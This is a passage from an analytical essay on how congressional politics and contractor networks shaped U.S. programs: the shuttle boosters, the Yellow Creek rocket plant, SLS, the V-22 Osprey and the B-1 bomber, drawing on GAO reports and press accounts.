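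In June 1986, 258 House members, well over half, asked NASA to end Thiokol's monopoly on shuttle boosters. Two Californians, the Republican Bill Lowery and the Democrat Vic Fazio, presented the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times article *End Monopoly on Boosters, NASA Urged*. Fazio represented Sacramento, where the rocket maker Aerojet was a large employer. He said NASA had "set up a process to kill the competition". Thiokol's spokesman replied that a second supplier would mean paying for extra factories, tools and tests.

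Utah had only three House members, but Senator Jake Garn chaired the appropriations subcommittee that handled NASA, and he had flown on the shuttle in April 1985. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, had served on a board that promoted business in Utah and had also run the agency when it first chose Thiokol. GAO later found that the 1973 award was proper and found no sign of a conflict of interest, though Senator Al Gore of Tennessee, who had requested the inquiry, still had questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

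These connections may have helped Thiokol, but NASA also had a practical reason to keep the company, as it had with North American after the Apollo fire. Thiokol had the only working production line, and a new supplier would have needed time and expensive tests while the fleet was grounded. Production of a redesigned booster began in August 1987, and the shuttle flew again in September 1988.

The 258 signatures also carried less weight than 258 votes, because the letter withheld no money and members gave up nothing by signing it. The dispute didn't clearly set Utah against every other state either, since Utah could have gained work from a competitor of Thiokol's. Hercules, based in Delaware, was building a $140 million plant for large boosters in Utah, 90 miles from Thiokol's.

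### The rocket plant at Yellow Creek

NASA planned to replace Thiokol's booster eventually. In late 1986 it began studying an Advanced Solid Rocket Motor, with all the main solid-rocket companies taking part. The conference paper *Advanced Solid Rocket Motor (ASRM)* argues that more automated production would make the boosters more consistent and reliable, and that this required a new factory. Congress approved the program in NASA's 1988 authorization act.

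The agency chose Yellow Creek, near Iuka, Mississippi, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had abandoned a half-built nuclear plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Government-Owned, Private Facility Options* reported that the plan would create 2,000 jobs. Yellow Creek was in the district of Jamie Whitten, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee. But the site was already federal property, so it is hard to separate political influence from convenience as reasons for the choice, as it is with Houston in 1961.

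Lockheed won the main contract to build new shuttle rocket boosters, and Mississippi's senators, Thad Cochran and Trent Lott, welcomed the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Picked to Build New Space Shuttle Rocket Boosters* reported that Lockheed's team included firms in Ohio and Texas, as well as Morton Thiokol, the company whose joint had failed on Challenger.

The case for a new motor soon weakened because the redesigned booster worked, while the new motor's costs rose. GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a status report on the program, put the development cost at $3.25 billion, about 95 percent above the earlier estimate, with the first flight two and a half years late. It attributed the increase mainly to a wider scope, higher construction costs and added reserves. Two advisory groups questioned whether NASA needed the motor.

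President George H. W. Bush proposed canceling the program in his budget for fiscal 1993. Congress had already appropriated about $1.2 billion for it through fiscal 1992. With Whitten still chairman, Congress kept the program going, though with less money than NASA had planned for. Local interests are a likely reason, since the program lacked presidential backing and the safety case for it was already weak.

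Whitten, who was in poor health, lost the chairmanship around the start of 1993. In February Scott Klug, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced a bill to end the program, with 75 cosponsors split almost evenly between the parties. In August GAO's *Advanced Solid Rocket Motor Status* (1993) reported no evidence of a significant safety problem with the boosters in use. It also found that reductions in yearly funding had added $575 million to the new motor's cost.

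The House voted three times that year to stop work on the motor, the last time in October by 401 to 30. Opponents now put the total cost at $4 billion and said that the motor wouldn't be ready until 2002, when NASA would nearly have finished the space station that the motor was meant to help build. The project's supporters put up little resistance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Vote Against Shuttle Engine Plan May Kill Project* (1993). The Senate had backed the motor, but its negotiators gave in to the House.

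The timing suggests that Whitten's position mattered, although his loss of power can't account for a margin of 371 votes. Members were also worried about the deficit, and the shuttle could fly without the new motor. A chairman can protect a project in committee and in negotiations with the Senate. Once Whitten could no longer do so, Yellow Creek had few other defenders, because most of its jobs were in one place.

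The government abandoned a $1.5 billion plant that was 80 percent complete, and about 1,000 construction workers lost their jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Towns Pay the Price When Government Ventures Fail* (1994) reported that state and local taxpayers, expecting a boom, had already paid for better schools, hospitals, sewers and roads. Thiokol planned to employ about 850 people at the site making rocket nozzles. A local insurance agent predicted they would be gone in three to five years. NASA later ordered that operation to close too, when it had about 90 workers, according to Aviation Week's *NASA shuts down Yellow Creek plant in cost-cutting move*.

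## The space shuttle after Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the shuttle after completing the International Space Station. Flights resumed in July 2005 and ended in July 2011. By then Congress had ordered a new rocket and told NASA to use the shuttle's contracts, workers and parts to build it.

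### What contractors expected in 2003

California's aerospace jobs had helped win Nixon's approval for the shuttle, but by 2003 few of those jobs still depended on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Disaster Won't Ground Aerospace Firms* (2003), Los Angeles County makers of missiles, spacecraft and their parts had cut their workforce from 19,400 to 1,100 in two decades. Boeing, which had bought Rockwell's space business, employed about 1,300 people on shuttle work in Southern California.

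The shuttle program had 120 subcontractors across the country, but the largest companies involved could have managed without it. Lockheed Martin, which made the fuel tanks, got 2 percent or less of its revenue from the shuttle. Boeing got about 3 percent of its revenue from all crewed spaceflight, including the space station. The exception was Alliant Techsystems, the new owner of Thiokol's booster business. It got 17 percent of its revenue from the shuttle, and its shares fell 12 percent on the first day of trading after the accident.

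Byron Callan, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, told investors not to expect major cuts to the space program and thought "the opposite might occur". He said contractors had already made plans with NASA for a halt in flights. After the Challenger accident, Tayco Engineering, a California supplier with 100 employees, developed a heater for the booster seals and won a NASA contract, and its annual sales eventually rose by 40 percent. Its president did not expect orders to drop after Columbia either.

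Callan based his forecast on support for human spaceflight in general. That support could benefit the contractors even if the government gave up the shuttle, as long as the same companies built its replacement.

### Constellation and the 2010 act

The next program was Constellation, which was to return astronauts to the Moon. Its first rocket, Ares I, used a lengthened shuttle booster from the Utah works as its first stage. A larger rocket, Ares V, was to have shuttle-type boosters and a core based on the shuttle's fuel tank. NASA planned to build rocket stages at its Michoud plant in New Orleans, where Lockheed Martin made the tanks. Lockheed Martin also won the contract for Orion, the crew capsule. Reusing working hardware was expected to save time and testing, and it kept the shuttle's factories in business.

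Constellation fell behind schedule and went over budget. In February 2010 President Obama proposed canceling it and paying private companies to take astronauts to the space station. NASA was about to retire the shuttle, so shuttle contractors stood to lose their work on both the old vehicle and its replacement at almost the same time.

Congress responded with the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2010*, which became law in October. It replaced Constellation's rockets with a single large one, the Space Launch System (SLS), and told NASA to continue with a capsule based on Orion. Several sections deal directly with contractors and sites:

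- NASA was to extend or modify existing vehicle contracts, including those for ground tests of solid rocket motors. The act gives two reasons, to limit the cost of ending contracts early and to support critical capabilities.
- It was to use the contracts, workforce and industrial base of the shuttle, Orion and Ares I. The act lists liquid-fuel engines, fuel tanks and solid rocket motors among the hardware.
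- It was to retain skills in making engines and large fuel tanks, and to refurbish a leftover shuttle tank partly for that purpose.
- It was to finish an engine test stand in Mississippi, with September 2013 as the goal.

The instructions on contracts and hardware applied only "to the extent practicable", so NASA had some freedom. But the act also called for a rocket that could lift at least 70 tons without an upper stage and 130 tons with one, and it set a target of having the core ready by the end of 2016. A new design would have had little chance of meeting that date. Even with shuttle parts, SLS did not fly until November 2022.

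Four senators usually get the credit for writing these provisions: Bill Nelson of Florida, which had the launch site; Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas, which had mission control; Orrin Hatch of Utah, which had the booster works; and Richard Shelby of Alabama, which had NASA's main rocket center. Nelson was a Democrat and the others were Republicans.

The act authorized $6.9 billion for SLS and $3.9 billion for the capsule over three years, compared with $1.3 billion for the commercial crew services Obama wanted. It authorized nothing for shuttle flights after fiscal 2011. Although these were only authorizations, they show that Congress was much more willing to give up the shuttle than to give up the shuttle's suppliers.

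The president had proposed something else, so his backing can't explain the result. The lack of a substitute partly explains it. Congress warned in the act's findings that the United States would soon depend on Russia's Soyuz to send people to the space station. That is a good argument for a new crew vehicle, but a trip to the station doesn't need a rocket that lifts 130 tons. Congress wanted the larger rocket for missions to the Moon and beyond, but it didn't schedule any.

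Keeping the Utah works open also had a military purpose, because the same industry makes motors for missiles. The act required NASA to consult the secretary of defense and report on how the shuttle's retirement would affect that industry. A senator with no interest in Utah's jobs could have supported that part of the law on military grounds.

Most of the shuttle's industrial base did carry over to the new program.

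| Part | Shuttle | SLS and Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel boosters | Thiokol, Utah | Northrop Grumman, at the same Utah works |
| Main engines | Rocketdyne, California | Its successor, Aerojet Rocketdyne, California |
| Fuel tank or core stage | Lockheed Martin, New Orleans | Boeing, New Orleans |
| Crew vehicle | Rockwell, California | Lockheed Martin, Florida |

The shuttle itself was retired in 2011, but most of the companies and government sites that had depended on it continued to work on crewed spaceflight. Utah's booster plant stayed open through two changes of owner, and the New Orleans plant stayed open under a different prime contractor. California kept the engine work but lost the crew vehicle. The first SLS engines were ones NASA had removed from the retired orbiters.

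### Layoffs in Florida

The people who prepared the shuttle for launch did much worse. Most of them worked for United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In May 2011 the company gave notice of 1,942 job cuts around Titusville, Florida, near the launch site. It planned to lay off nearly 2,900 people across all its locations by the end of August. According to Overby, Hutchison told a Senate hearing that summer that the shuttle workforce had already shrunk from 14,000 to about 7,000.

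NASA nevertheless bought from 396 of the 435 House districts that year. Scott Pace, a former NASA official, told Overby that in theory it might be most efficient to put all 18,000 NASA employees behind a fence in Florida, "feed aluminum in one end and have rockets come out the other". He said NASA didn't work that way because talent is spread across the country and people want contracts spread too.

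That breadth did not save the jobs in Titusville. Contractors in the 396 districts supplied all of NASA's programs, including science and aeronautics, and a firm that sold parts for a space telescope had no reason to fight for launch crews in Florida. The launch crews' work also could not continue without the shuttle. The new program, SLS, needed engineers and factory workers years before it needed launch crews, so in 2011 it gave Utah's booster makers work but had little for technicians who serviced orbiters.

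Political power didn't save United Space Alliance's workers either, although one of Florida's senators had helped write the 2010 NASA authorization act. SpaceRef's *Committee Approves Hutchison Cosponsored Bill to Preserve America's Human Spaceflight Capabilities* (2010) describes a temporary ban on large staff cuts at NASA's centers while the agency studied how to manage them. The ban protected government employees but left United Space Alliance free to dismiss its own. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which jointly owned the company, kept major contracts for SLS and Orion while it laid off thousands, so a map of suppliers would have shown very little of the loss.

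### The attempt to end SLS

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending SLS and Orion after two more flights. SLS had flown once by then, without a crew. Under the proposal, NASA would then buy trips to the Moon from companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin and focus on Mars, according to Ars Technica's *Congress moves to reject bulk of White House’s proposed NASA cuts* (2025).

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to put $10 billion for NASA into that summer's reconciliation act, a budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report* (2026) puts the share for SLS at $4.1 billion, or $1.025 billion a year through fiscal 2029. Congress provided the money well ahead of time, as it had for Endeavour.

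Congress rejected the cancellation again in January 2026, in the appropriations for fiscal 2026. NASA may not move money for SLS and Orion elsewhere until a commercial alternative has proved at least as capable. If NASA holds a competition for Artemis launches, it must include an option based on SLS unless Congress decides otherwise. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Those margins are weak evidence of support for SLS, because the bill also funded other departments. Congress had rejected almost all the administration's proposed cuts to NASA, including a 47 percent cut to science, so the rocket benefited from wide support for the agency.

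The two are easier to separate in a House committee's bill for fiscal 2027, because it kept NASA's total funding flat and moved money within it. In *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill*, Kiraly (2026) compared the bill's figures with the previous year's, counting money from the reconciliation act.

| | Fiscal 2026 ($ billion) | House committee, fiscal 2027 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
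| SLS | 2.33 | 2.60 | +11% |
| Orion | 1.44 | 1.40 | −3% |
| Science | 7.25 | 6.00 | −17% |

The committee preferred the rocket to science, but the table overstates how far it exceeded NASA's request. *House appropriators approve spending bill that keeps NASA budget flat* (2026) noted that the $2.6 billion for SLS was more than $1 billion above the request, but that about $1 billion of it was money Cruz had secured the year before. The new appropriation was therefore close to the request. All the committee's Democrats voted against the bill, mainly over its provisions on other departments.

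Members of Congress defended SLS mostly by pointing to the lack of a replacement. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, who chaired the Senate subcommittee for NASA, opposed "premature terminations" of SLS and Orion before commercial systems were ready. His case grew stronger in April 2026, when SLS launched four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, which no commercial system had yet done. Kiraly, who lobbies Congress for The Planetary Society, credited both the flight and the political coalition that several administrations had built. The other main argument is competition with China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from its Republican members, presents NASA's funding as a way to win the race to the Moon.

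These reasons are plausible and would justify keeping SLS until something else works. The rule about future competitions is harder to justify this way, because it gives the SLS contractors a place even after another company has a rocket ready. If Congress cared only about reaching the Moon, it could let NASA choose the best offer. The rule makes more sense if Congress also wanted to protect the companies.

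### A cheaper rocket

Congress did not insist on every part of SLS. Ars Technica's *Lawmakers writing NASA’s budget want a cheaper upper stage* (2025) reported in July that a House draft rejected the cancellation but left room for major changes to the rocket. In 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, dropped the new upper stage that Boeing was developing. He also stopped work on a second launch platform because it was still years from completion, although much of its structure was already built. The Russian technology site iXBT's *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету* (2026) reports that he wants to end the rocket's reputation for costing $4 billion a launch.

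NASA is now considering a longer version of the Centaur V, an upper stage that United Launch Alliance already produces. Boeing and Lockheed Martin founded that company too, so a change of hardware would, as in 2010, send work to a business with ties to the old contractors. The network is also gaining members, since some equipment from the canceled stage and platform went to Blue Origin, which is developing a lunar lander.

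In March 2026 NASA asked industry how it might replace the existing system. According to Isaacman, none of the answers offered a complete substitute for 2028 or 2029. He expects Orion to keep flying into the 2030s, possibly on other rockets. As of its October update, NASA planned to launch Artemis III on SLS in 2027 to practice docking in Earth orbit, and Artemis IV in 2028 to land on the Moon.

The same update describes a possible threat to suppliers other than cancellation. NASA redesigned and built a fuel-line part itself in five months, for about a tenth of an outside company's estimate, and the program's manager wants to rebuild the agency's own skills and outsource less. On 23 November the White House asked Congress for another $2 billion for Artemis, partly to manufacture more in-house. Its list included "SLS-related hardware", according to Smith's *White House Requests Billions for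 NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026). The same administration had tried to end the rocket eighteen months earlier. If NASA takes over much of the manufacturing, SLS could survive while some of its suppliers lose their orders, the reverse of what happened to the shuttle.

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by late November, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. The administration had requested $18.8 billion for NASA, while a Senate subcommittee had proposed $24.9 billion (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026). In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), the Planetary Society expected the final decision to fall to the Congress that takes office in January, with Democratic majorities and more than 125 new members.

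## The V-22 Osprey

The Trump administration tried to end SLS through a budget request, which Congress rejected. Dick Cheney, defense secretary from 1989 to 1993, went further with the V-22 Osprey. He canceled it, and when Congress funded it anyway, he refused to spend much of the money.

The Osprey is a military transport whose engines and rotors tilt so it can take off and land like a helicopter and fly like a propeller airplane. The Marine Corps version carries 24 troops at about 290 miles per hour, much faster than the CH-46 helicopters it was designed to replace.

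### The contractors

Bell Helicopter, part of Textron, and Boeing's helicopter division build the Osprey. O'Rourke (2009), in *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft*, places the main sites in three states. Boeing assembled the fuselage in Philadelphia. Bell made the rotors and drive system in Fort Worth, Texas, and finished the aircraft in Amarillo. Allison, now part of Rolls-Royce, made the engines in Indianapolis.

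Counts of the wider network vary. *To Clip an Osprey's Wings* (Jensen, 1991), a Marine colonel's paper for the National War College, reported that almost 40 states would have a stake in production and that the program would employ about 35,000 people. *The V-22 Controversy* (Tracy, 1992), another Marine officer's paper for the same college, reported dozens of subcontractors in 47 states. *Team Osprey*, a much later Defense.info article by a Bell manager, claims more than 500 suppliers spread across nearly every state.

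Jensen and Tracy counted states but gave no figure for congressional districts. Dozens of firms spread across 47 states would average one or two per state. Unless those firms each had many suppliers, most of the 435 House districts had no Osprey work in 1992.

### Cheney against Congress, 1989–1992

According to Jensen, Navy Secretary John Lehman offered the aircraft to the Marine Corps in 1981, after he saw an experimental tilt-rotor fly at the Paris Air Show. The head of Marine aviation declined because he thought the technology was too risky, but Lehman persisted, and by 1986 the Marines were the program's strongest supporters. The Army had planned to buy 231 Ospreys but stopped paying in fiscal 1985, apparently to protect its own helicopter program.

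The Reagan administration's last budget, in January 1989, included the Osprey. Cheney took office in March and removed it in April, a month after the aircraft's first flight. The expected price had risen from $24 million an aircraft in 1986 to $35 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *V-22 Osprey*, while the planned number had fallen from 923 to 602. Cheney told the House Armed Services Committee that helicopters could perform the Osprey's "very narrow mission". He was looking for savings in programs not yet in production, because most of their cost still lay ahead. Those programs also supported fewer jobs, which gave them less protection from cuts.

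Congress rejected the helicopters that Cheney wanted instead and funded more Osprey research. It provided no new production money for fiscal 1990 because both sides had agreed to wait for an independent study. But GAO (1990) noted that House and Senate negotiators expected the Pentagon to spend the rest of the previous year's production money so that production could still start in 1991. The Pentagon instead used part of that money to pay for ending the program and held back the rest.

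Withholding money that Congress has appropriated is called impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president delay spending to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings from changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where another law allows it. It does not let him delay spending because he disagrees with Congress's choice. In March 1990 GAO ruled that the Osprey delay was unauthorized because it was based on such a disagreement.

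The independent study, delivered in April 1990, favored the Osprey as the most cost-effective option for every mission it examined. A Pentagon office had written four months earlier that the study would not affect Cheney's decision, and the department now replied that it still could not afford the aircraft. In August its officials drew up arguments to use in Congress, including that the Osprey had a "lower defense priority/high constituent priority". Congress nevertheless funded research and the first purchases for a set of test aircraft for fiscal 1991, and it barred the Pentagon from spending the research money on helicopters.

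In 1991 Cheney accepted further research, but his comptroller, Sean O'Keefe, told two House subcommittees in April that Cheney had "no intention of proceeding with production". That month Congress gave the Pentagon 60 days to commit the money left from fiscal 1989, and the Pentagon released it in May. The Pentagon kept withholding the money for the test aircraft, and GAO (1991) found that this was also unauthorized. In June a prototype crashed on its first flight because of faulty wiring, but nobody died.

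Congress then increased its funding, directing the Pentagon to spend almost $800 million on new test aircraft for fiscal 1992. According to Jensen, this was nearly $200 million more than Bell and Boeing had said they needed. GAO had supported Congress on the law, but its *1992 Navy Budget* (1991) advised Congress that it could do without a planned $625 million addition for the Osprey.

| Money appropriated | Purpose | What the Pentagon did |
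|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1989: $333.9 million | Start of production | Used $133.9 million for termination and other costs; released the other $200 million in May 1991 |
| Fiscal 1991: $165 million | First purchases for test aircraft | Withheld it and asked Congress to move it to research |
| Fiscal 1992: $790 million, probably including the $165 million | Building and testing new aircraft | Withheld it until August 1992 |

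In the spring of 1992 several members of Congress threatened to sue Cheney. In June, GAO's *Impoundment Control* (1992) rejected the Pentagon's explanation that technical delays had kept it from spending the $790 million. According to FAS, congressional Republicans also suggested that the dispute was hurting President Bush's reelection campaign, especially in Texas and Pennsylvania. Cheney gave way and proposed spending $1.5 billion on development over two years, though he made clear he still opposed the aircraft.

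Tracy speculates that Cheney canceled the Osprey to distract Congress from strategic weapons he cared about more. Congress funded about 95 percent of Cheney's fiscal 1990 request, but Tracy adds that this is roughly the usual share, so it is not evidence for the theory.

### The crash of July 1992

On 20 July 1992, leaking or failed hydraulic parts started a fire in a prototype as it was landing at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. The aircraft crashed, killing all seven people aboard.

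The crash gave members who doubted the Osprey an opportunity, because Congress could still cancel the withheld money. The Pentagon had to release it unless Congress passed a bill cancelling it within 45 days of session. That period ended on 3 August, two weeks after the crash. Congress had not passed a bill, and the Pentagon released all the money that day, as GAO (1992) confirmed. Congress then fully funded the program for fiscal 1993.

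Nothing suggests that the deaths changed a vote. Tracy's history of the dispute, finished five months after the crash, does not mention it. But Congress did not hold comparable votes on the Osprey just before and just after the crash, so a few members could have changed their minds without the voting record showing it. The deaths delayed the aircraft, which did not resume test flights until August 1993.

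### Why Congress kept it

Representative Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, organized the Osprey's supporters in the House. His district would build part of the aircraft, and critics accused him of defending pork. He replied that any alternative would also be pork, since another member's constituents would build it. The choice of aircraft was also a choice of contractors, which explains why members from Texas and Pennsylvania preferred the Osprey, but not why most other members did.

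Weldon's coalition included liberals such as Ron Dellums and Barney Frank and conservatives such as Bob Dornan. Unlike the Yellow Creek rocket plant, which had depended on Jamie Whitten, the Osprey didn't depend on one powerful member. House Speaker Jim Wright represented Fort Worth, but he left Congress in mid-1989, before most of the dispute. Some members also supported the Osprey because they hoped tilt-rotors would transform civil aviation, and others because they feared Japan or Europe would build them first.

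The Marine Corps was the program's most important ally. Its commandant, General Alfred Gray, officially supported the president's budget, but when members of Congress asked for his own opinion at hearings, he said the Osprey was the only acceptable replacement for the CH-46. Bell and Boeing also asked prominent former Marines, including business leaders, to contact Congress, so some of the pressure came from people with no contract to lose. Tracy thought the program would probably have died as a pork project without the Marines. He was a Marine himself and may have been inclined to credit them, but O'Rourke, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, also calls their support a key reason Congress kept the program.

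Marine support had limits, because the Corps has no vote in Congress and its officers answer to the defense secretary. By late 1991, according to Jensen, when Marine officials were asked about the Osprey, they could only reply that they supported the president's budget. Someone in Congress had to keep reopening the question, and Weldon had two reasons to do it, the military argument and the jobs in his district. Local jobs also help explain why Cheney gave way when he did. The warnings about Bush's campaign concerned the two states where Bell and Boeing would build the aircraft, with no visible mention of the small orders in the other 45 states.

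The Army's withdrawal shows how much the program depended on having a service that wanted the aircraft. Bell and Boeing lost 231 planned sales, and Congress kept the program alive without the Army. But full development didn't begin until 1986, so the companies had fewer jobs to defend when the Army left than when Cheney tried to cancel the program.

A struggle with Cheney over authority gave Congress another motive to support the Osprey. Tracy, citing an interview with a Senate committee staff member, writes that the aircraft became a "manhood issue" once Cheney ignored the law. Jensen likewise reported that some members supported it just because Cheney wouldn't deal with them. This may be why Congress gave the program more money for fiscal 1992 than the contractors had said it needed, which neither military need nor lobbying explains very well.

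The Marines needed a new transport, which gave members of Congress from any state a respectable reason to vote for the Osprey. Because production jobs were at stake, a few members had reason to lead the fight for the program, and the White House had reason to end the fight before an election. Suppliers in 47 states would probably not have been enough without the Marines, since the B-2 and F-22 programs also had wide supplier networks and still lost most of their planned orders.

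### The crashes of 2000

The Clinton administration revived the Osprey, and the Pentagon began buying small numbers in fiscal 1997. On 8 April 2000, during a training exercise in Arizona, a pilot descended too steeply and his Osprey lost lift. The crash killed 19 Marines. Testing resumed within two months. On 11 December, a hydraulic line burst on another Osprey in North Carolina, and a software fault made it uncontrollable. It crashed, killing all four Marines aboard.

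The Marine Corps grounded the fleet, and the Pentagon postponed a decision on full production that was due that month. The Pentagon's test director had reported in November that the aircraft was too unreliable and hard to maintain. In January 2001 the commander of the Osprey squadron admitted falsifying maintenance records. Cheney, one of the program's best-known opponents, returned to office as vice president the same month, when the case for the program was at its weakest.

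A review panel appointed by the outgoing defense secretary, William Cohen, recommended in April that the program continue. It found many faults but nothing wrong with the basic idea of a tilt-rotor, and called for cutting production to the "bare minimum" while engineers fixed the aircraft. A retired Marine general chaired the panel, which may have helped the Osprey, but a separate review led by NASA later reached a similar conclusion about the technology. At a Senate hearing in May, members worried that false records might have hidden problems from the Pentagon.

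Congress wrote the panel's advice into law. Until the defense secretary certified that the Osprey was safe, reliable, maintainable and effective, the law limited production to the lowest rate that would keep the line going. The Pentagon also asked to cut $475 million from production and add $80 million for redesign and testing.

Program officials put the minimum production rate at 12 aircraft a year. The Pentagon's comptroller and the Marine commandant said that buying 12 in fiscal 2002 would keep the subcontractors in business while engineers fixed the aircraft. Suppliers had an influence on the program that didn't depend on lobbying, because restarting production would have been slower and more expensive if small firms had closed or moved to other work. The disadvantage was that the government kept buying aircraft before it knew whether they were safe.

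| Fiscal year | Ospreys bought in the regular budget |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11 |
| 2001 | 9 |
| 2002 | 9 |
| 2003–2006 | 11 a year |
| 2007 | 16 |
| 2008 | 24 |
| 2009 | 36 |

The Pentagon had once planned to buy more than twice the minimum in fiscal 2002, so the slowdown deprived suppliers of a great deal of expected work but very little of the work they already had. A member of Congress could therefore vote to restrict production on safety grounds without putting many existing jobs at risk.

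Flights resumed in May 2002, after a pause of about 17 months. Engineers had rerouted the hydraulic lines and improved the warning system. The Navy also dropped some requirements, including one that the aircraft be able to land in helicopter mode without engine power. The Pentagon approved full production in 2005, and the Marines first took the Osprey to war in 2007, in Iraq.

In March 2008 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $10.4 billion contract for 167 Ospreys. It expected to save $427 million compared with yearly contracts. By 2008 the average purchase price of an Osprey was about $94.5 million, nearly three times the 1989 estimate before adjusting for inflation. Long contracts also protect a program, because ending one early costs money. When defense cuts seemed likely, the manufacturers pushed for another long contract, which Defense Industry Daily's *V-22 Osprey* describes as an attempt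 to lock the government in with cancellation penalties. By 2008 the program was already much harder to stop than when Cheney had tried to cancel it.

Congress still complained about the aircraft. In May 2009 Edolphus Towns, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, ended a hearing after a few minutes because the Pentagon had not handed over reports on the Osprey's performance in Iraq. That year's budget request nevertheless included 35 more Ospreys.

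### Accidents since 2022

By July 2025, 65 people had died in Osprey accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Thirty of them died in crashes in 1992 and 2000, before the aircraft entered service in 2007. The other 35 had died since then, 20 of them in four accidents in 2022 and 2023.

Mechanical failures caused two of the four accidents. In June 2022, a clutch in the drive system slipped and suddenly re-engaged over California, killing five Marines. In November 2023, a gearbox broke up near Japan, killing eight members of the Air Force. Investigators also faulted the pilot in the Japan accident for not landing sooner after repeated warnings. Investigators blamed pilot error for the other two accidents, in Norway and Australia.

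The Osprey's safety record varies by service. From fiscal 2015 to 2024, Marine Ospreys had 2.56 accidents of the most serious class per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the average of 2.67 for all Marine aircraft. Air Force Ospreys had 11.55, seven times the Air Force average. The Air Force flies far fewer Ospreys, so a handful of accidents can raise its rate a lot, and it often flies them on difficult missions.

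The Navy command that manages the program grounded every Osprey in December 2023. It let them fly again in March 2024, but only within 30 minutes of a place to land. A near-crash in New Mexico that November led to a second, brief grounding.

The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation of the Osprey in December 2023 and held a hearing in June 2024. Responsible Statecraft's *The US Military Chases Shiny New Things And The Ranks Suffer*, an article critical of the program, pointed out that the hearing was not held by the Armed Services Committee. That committee deals with the program every year and has closer ties to the military and its contractors. This may have made it more reluctant to hold a hearing, but it did demand briefings on repairs and upgrades. Oversight asked the Pentagon for records of all serious Osprey accidents since 1991. More than a year later, it was still unclear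 whether the Pentagon had supplied them.

Congress mostly responded with money for repairs. For fiscal 2024, it told the Pentagon to rebuild the engine housings on at least 24 Ospreys and authorized five more Navy aircraft than the Pentagon had planned to buy. For fiscal 2025, it authorized an extra $60 million for safety improvements, and its final appropriation was $525 million, about $10 million less than the Pentagon had requested. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $590 million, none of it for new aircraft, and the House and Senate Armed Services committees both recommended that amount.

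By then little production was left to cancel. The government had bought 469 Ospreys for the three services. Kaneshiro (2026) reported in *DCMA accepts final MV-22 Osprey fuselage* that the Pentagon had accepted the last Marine fuselage in October 2025. The production line is due to close in fiscal 2028. The program office had planned to return the fleet to full operations during 2026, once improved gearbox parts were available.

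Canceling the Osprey in 1989 would have saved most of the cost of buying it, but canceling it today would mean retiring aircraft that the government has already paid for. The Marines no longer have the CH-46 as an alternative, and one of their officials told Congress that the first flight restrictions had hampered about 75 percent of their assault transport. The Marines' dependence on the Osprey explains Congress's patience since 2022 at least as well as the suppliers' interests do.

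The suppliers' work increasingly comes from spare parts, repairs and upgrades, and the Marines hope to fly the Osprey until 2055. Some of that work results from safety problems. In early 2023 Bell and Boeing received $12.7 million to develop a new clutch and $53.6 million for a system that detects worn gearboxes. Bell also has a smaller successor to build for the Army, which abandoned the Osprey in the 1980s but has chosen the new tilt-rotor to replace its Black Hawk helicopters.

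## The B-1, B-2 and F-22 aircraft

The B-1 and B-2 bombers and the F-22 fighter had suppliers in more than 40 states, as the Osprey did, but their outcomes differed. President Carter canceled the B-1, but President Reagan revived it and bought 100. The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2s but got 21. It once planned to buy about 750 F-22s, but production ended at 187 after the fighter's supporters lost a Senate vote in 2009.

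### The B-1 and its lobbyists

The Air Force wanted the B-1 to fly into the Soviet Union at treetop height, near the speed of sound, and drop nuclear weapons. The prime contractor was Rockwell, which was also building the space shuttle's orbiters. According to *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary*, Kotz's article on how the Air Force and Rockwell lobbied for the bomber, the contractor network included 5,200 companies in 48 states.

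Kotz links the lobbying to a change in Congress. Until the early 1970s, a contractor could rely on a few powerful committee chairmen. Democratic reformers then weakened the chairmen, so contractors needed support from many more members, and more members wanted a share of the work. In 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee cut $100 million from the B-1 because it was unhappy with the program's management. The next year 31 senators voted to halve the development money, and 94 House members voted to kill the aircraft. Both proposals lost badly, but the Air Force and Rockwell took them as a warning.

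During the debate on the 1975 budget, Air Force officers and Rockwell officials met regularly at the Pentagon to match each member of Congress with the person most likely to persuade them, which they called "who's on who". Their tally sheets recorded how all 535 members had voted and would probably vote next, with the lobbying assignments in code. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to the lobbyist for Avco, which had a subcontract worth up to $1 billion to build the B-1's wings in Nashville. Other members might hear from the president of the United Automobile Workers. Kotz argues that the officers were breaking a federal law against lobbying by the executive branch.

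The campaign failed after Carter became president. In June 1977 he canceled production and chose to arm the older B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, which their crews could launch from outside Soviet air defenses. The Air Force still wanted the B-1, but Congress went along with Carter. The network was probably much smaller then than Kotz's count of 48 states suggests, because that count covers the whole program and Rockwell had so far built only prototypes. Carter acted before many production jobs existed, as Cheney later did with the Osprey.

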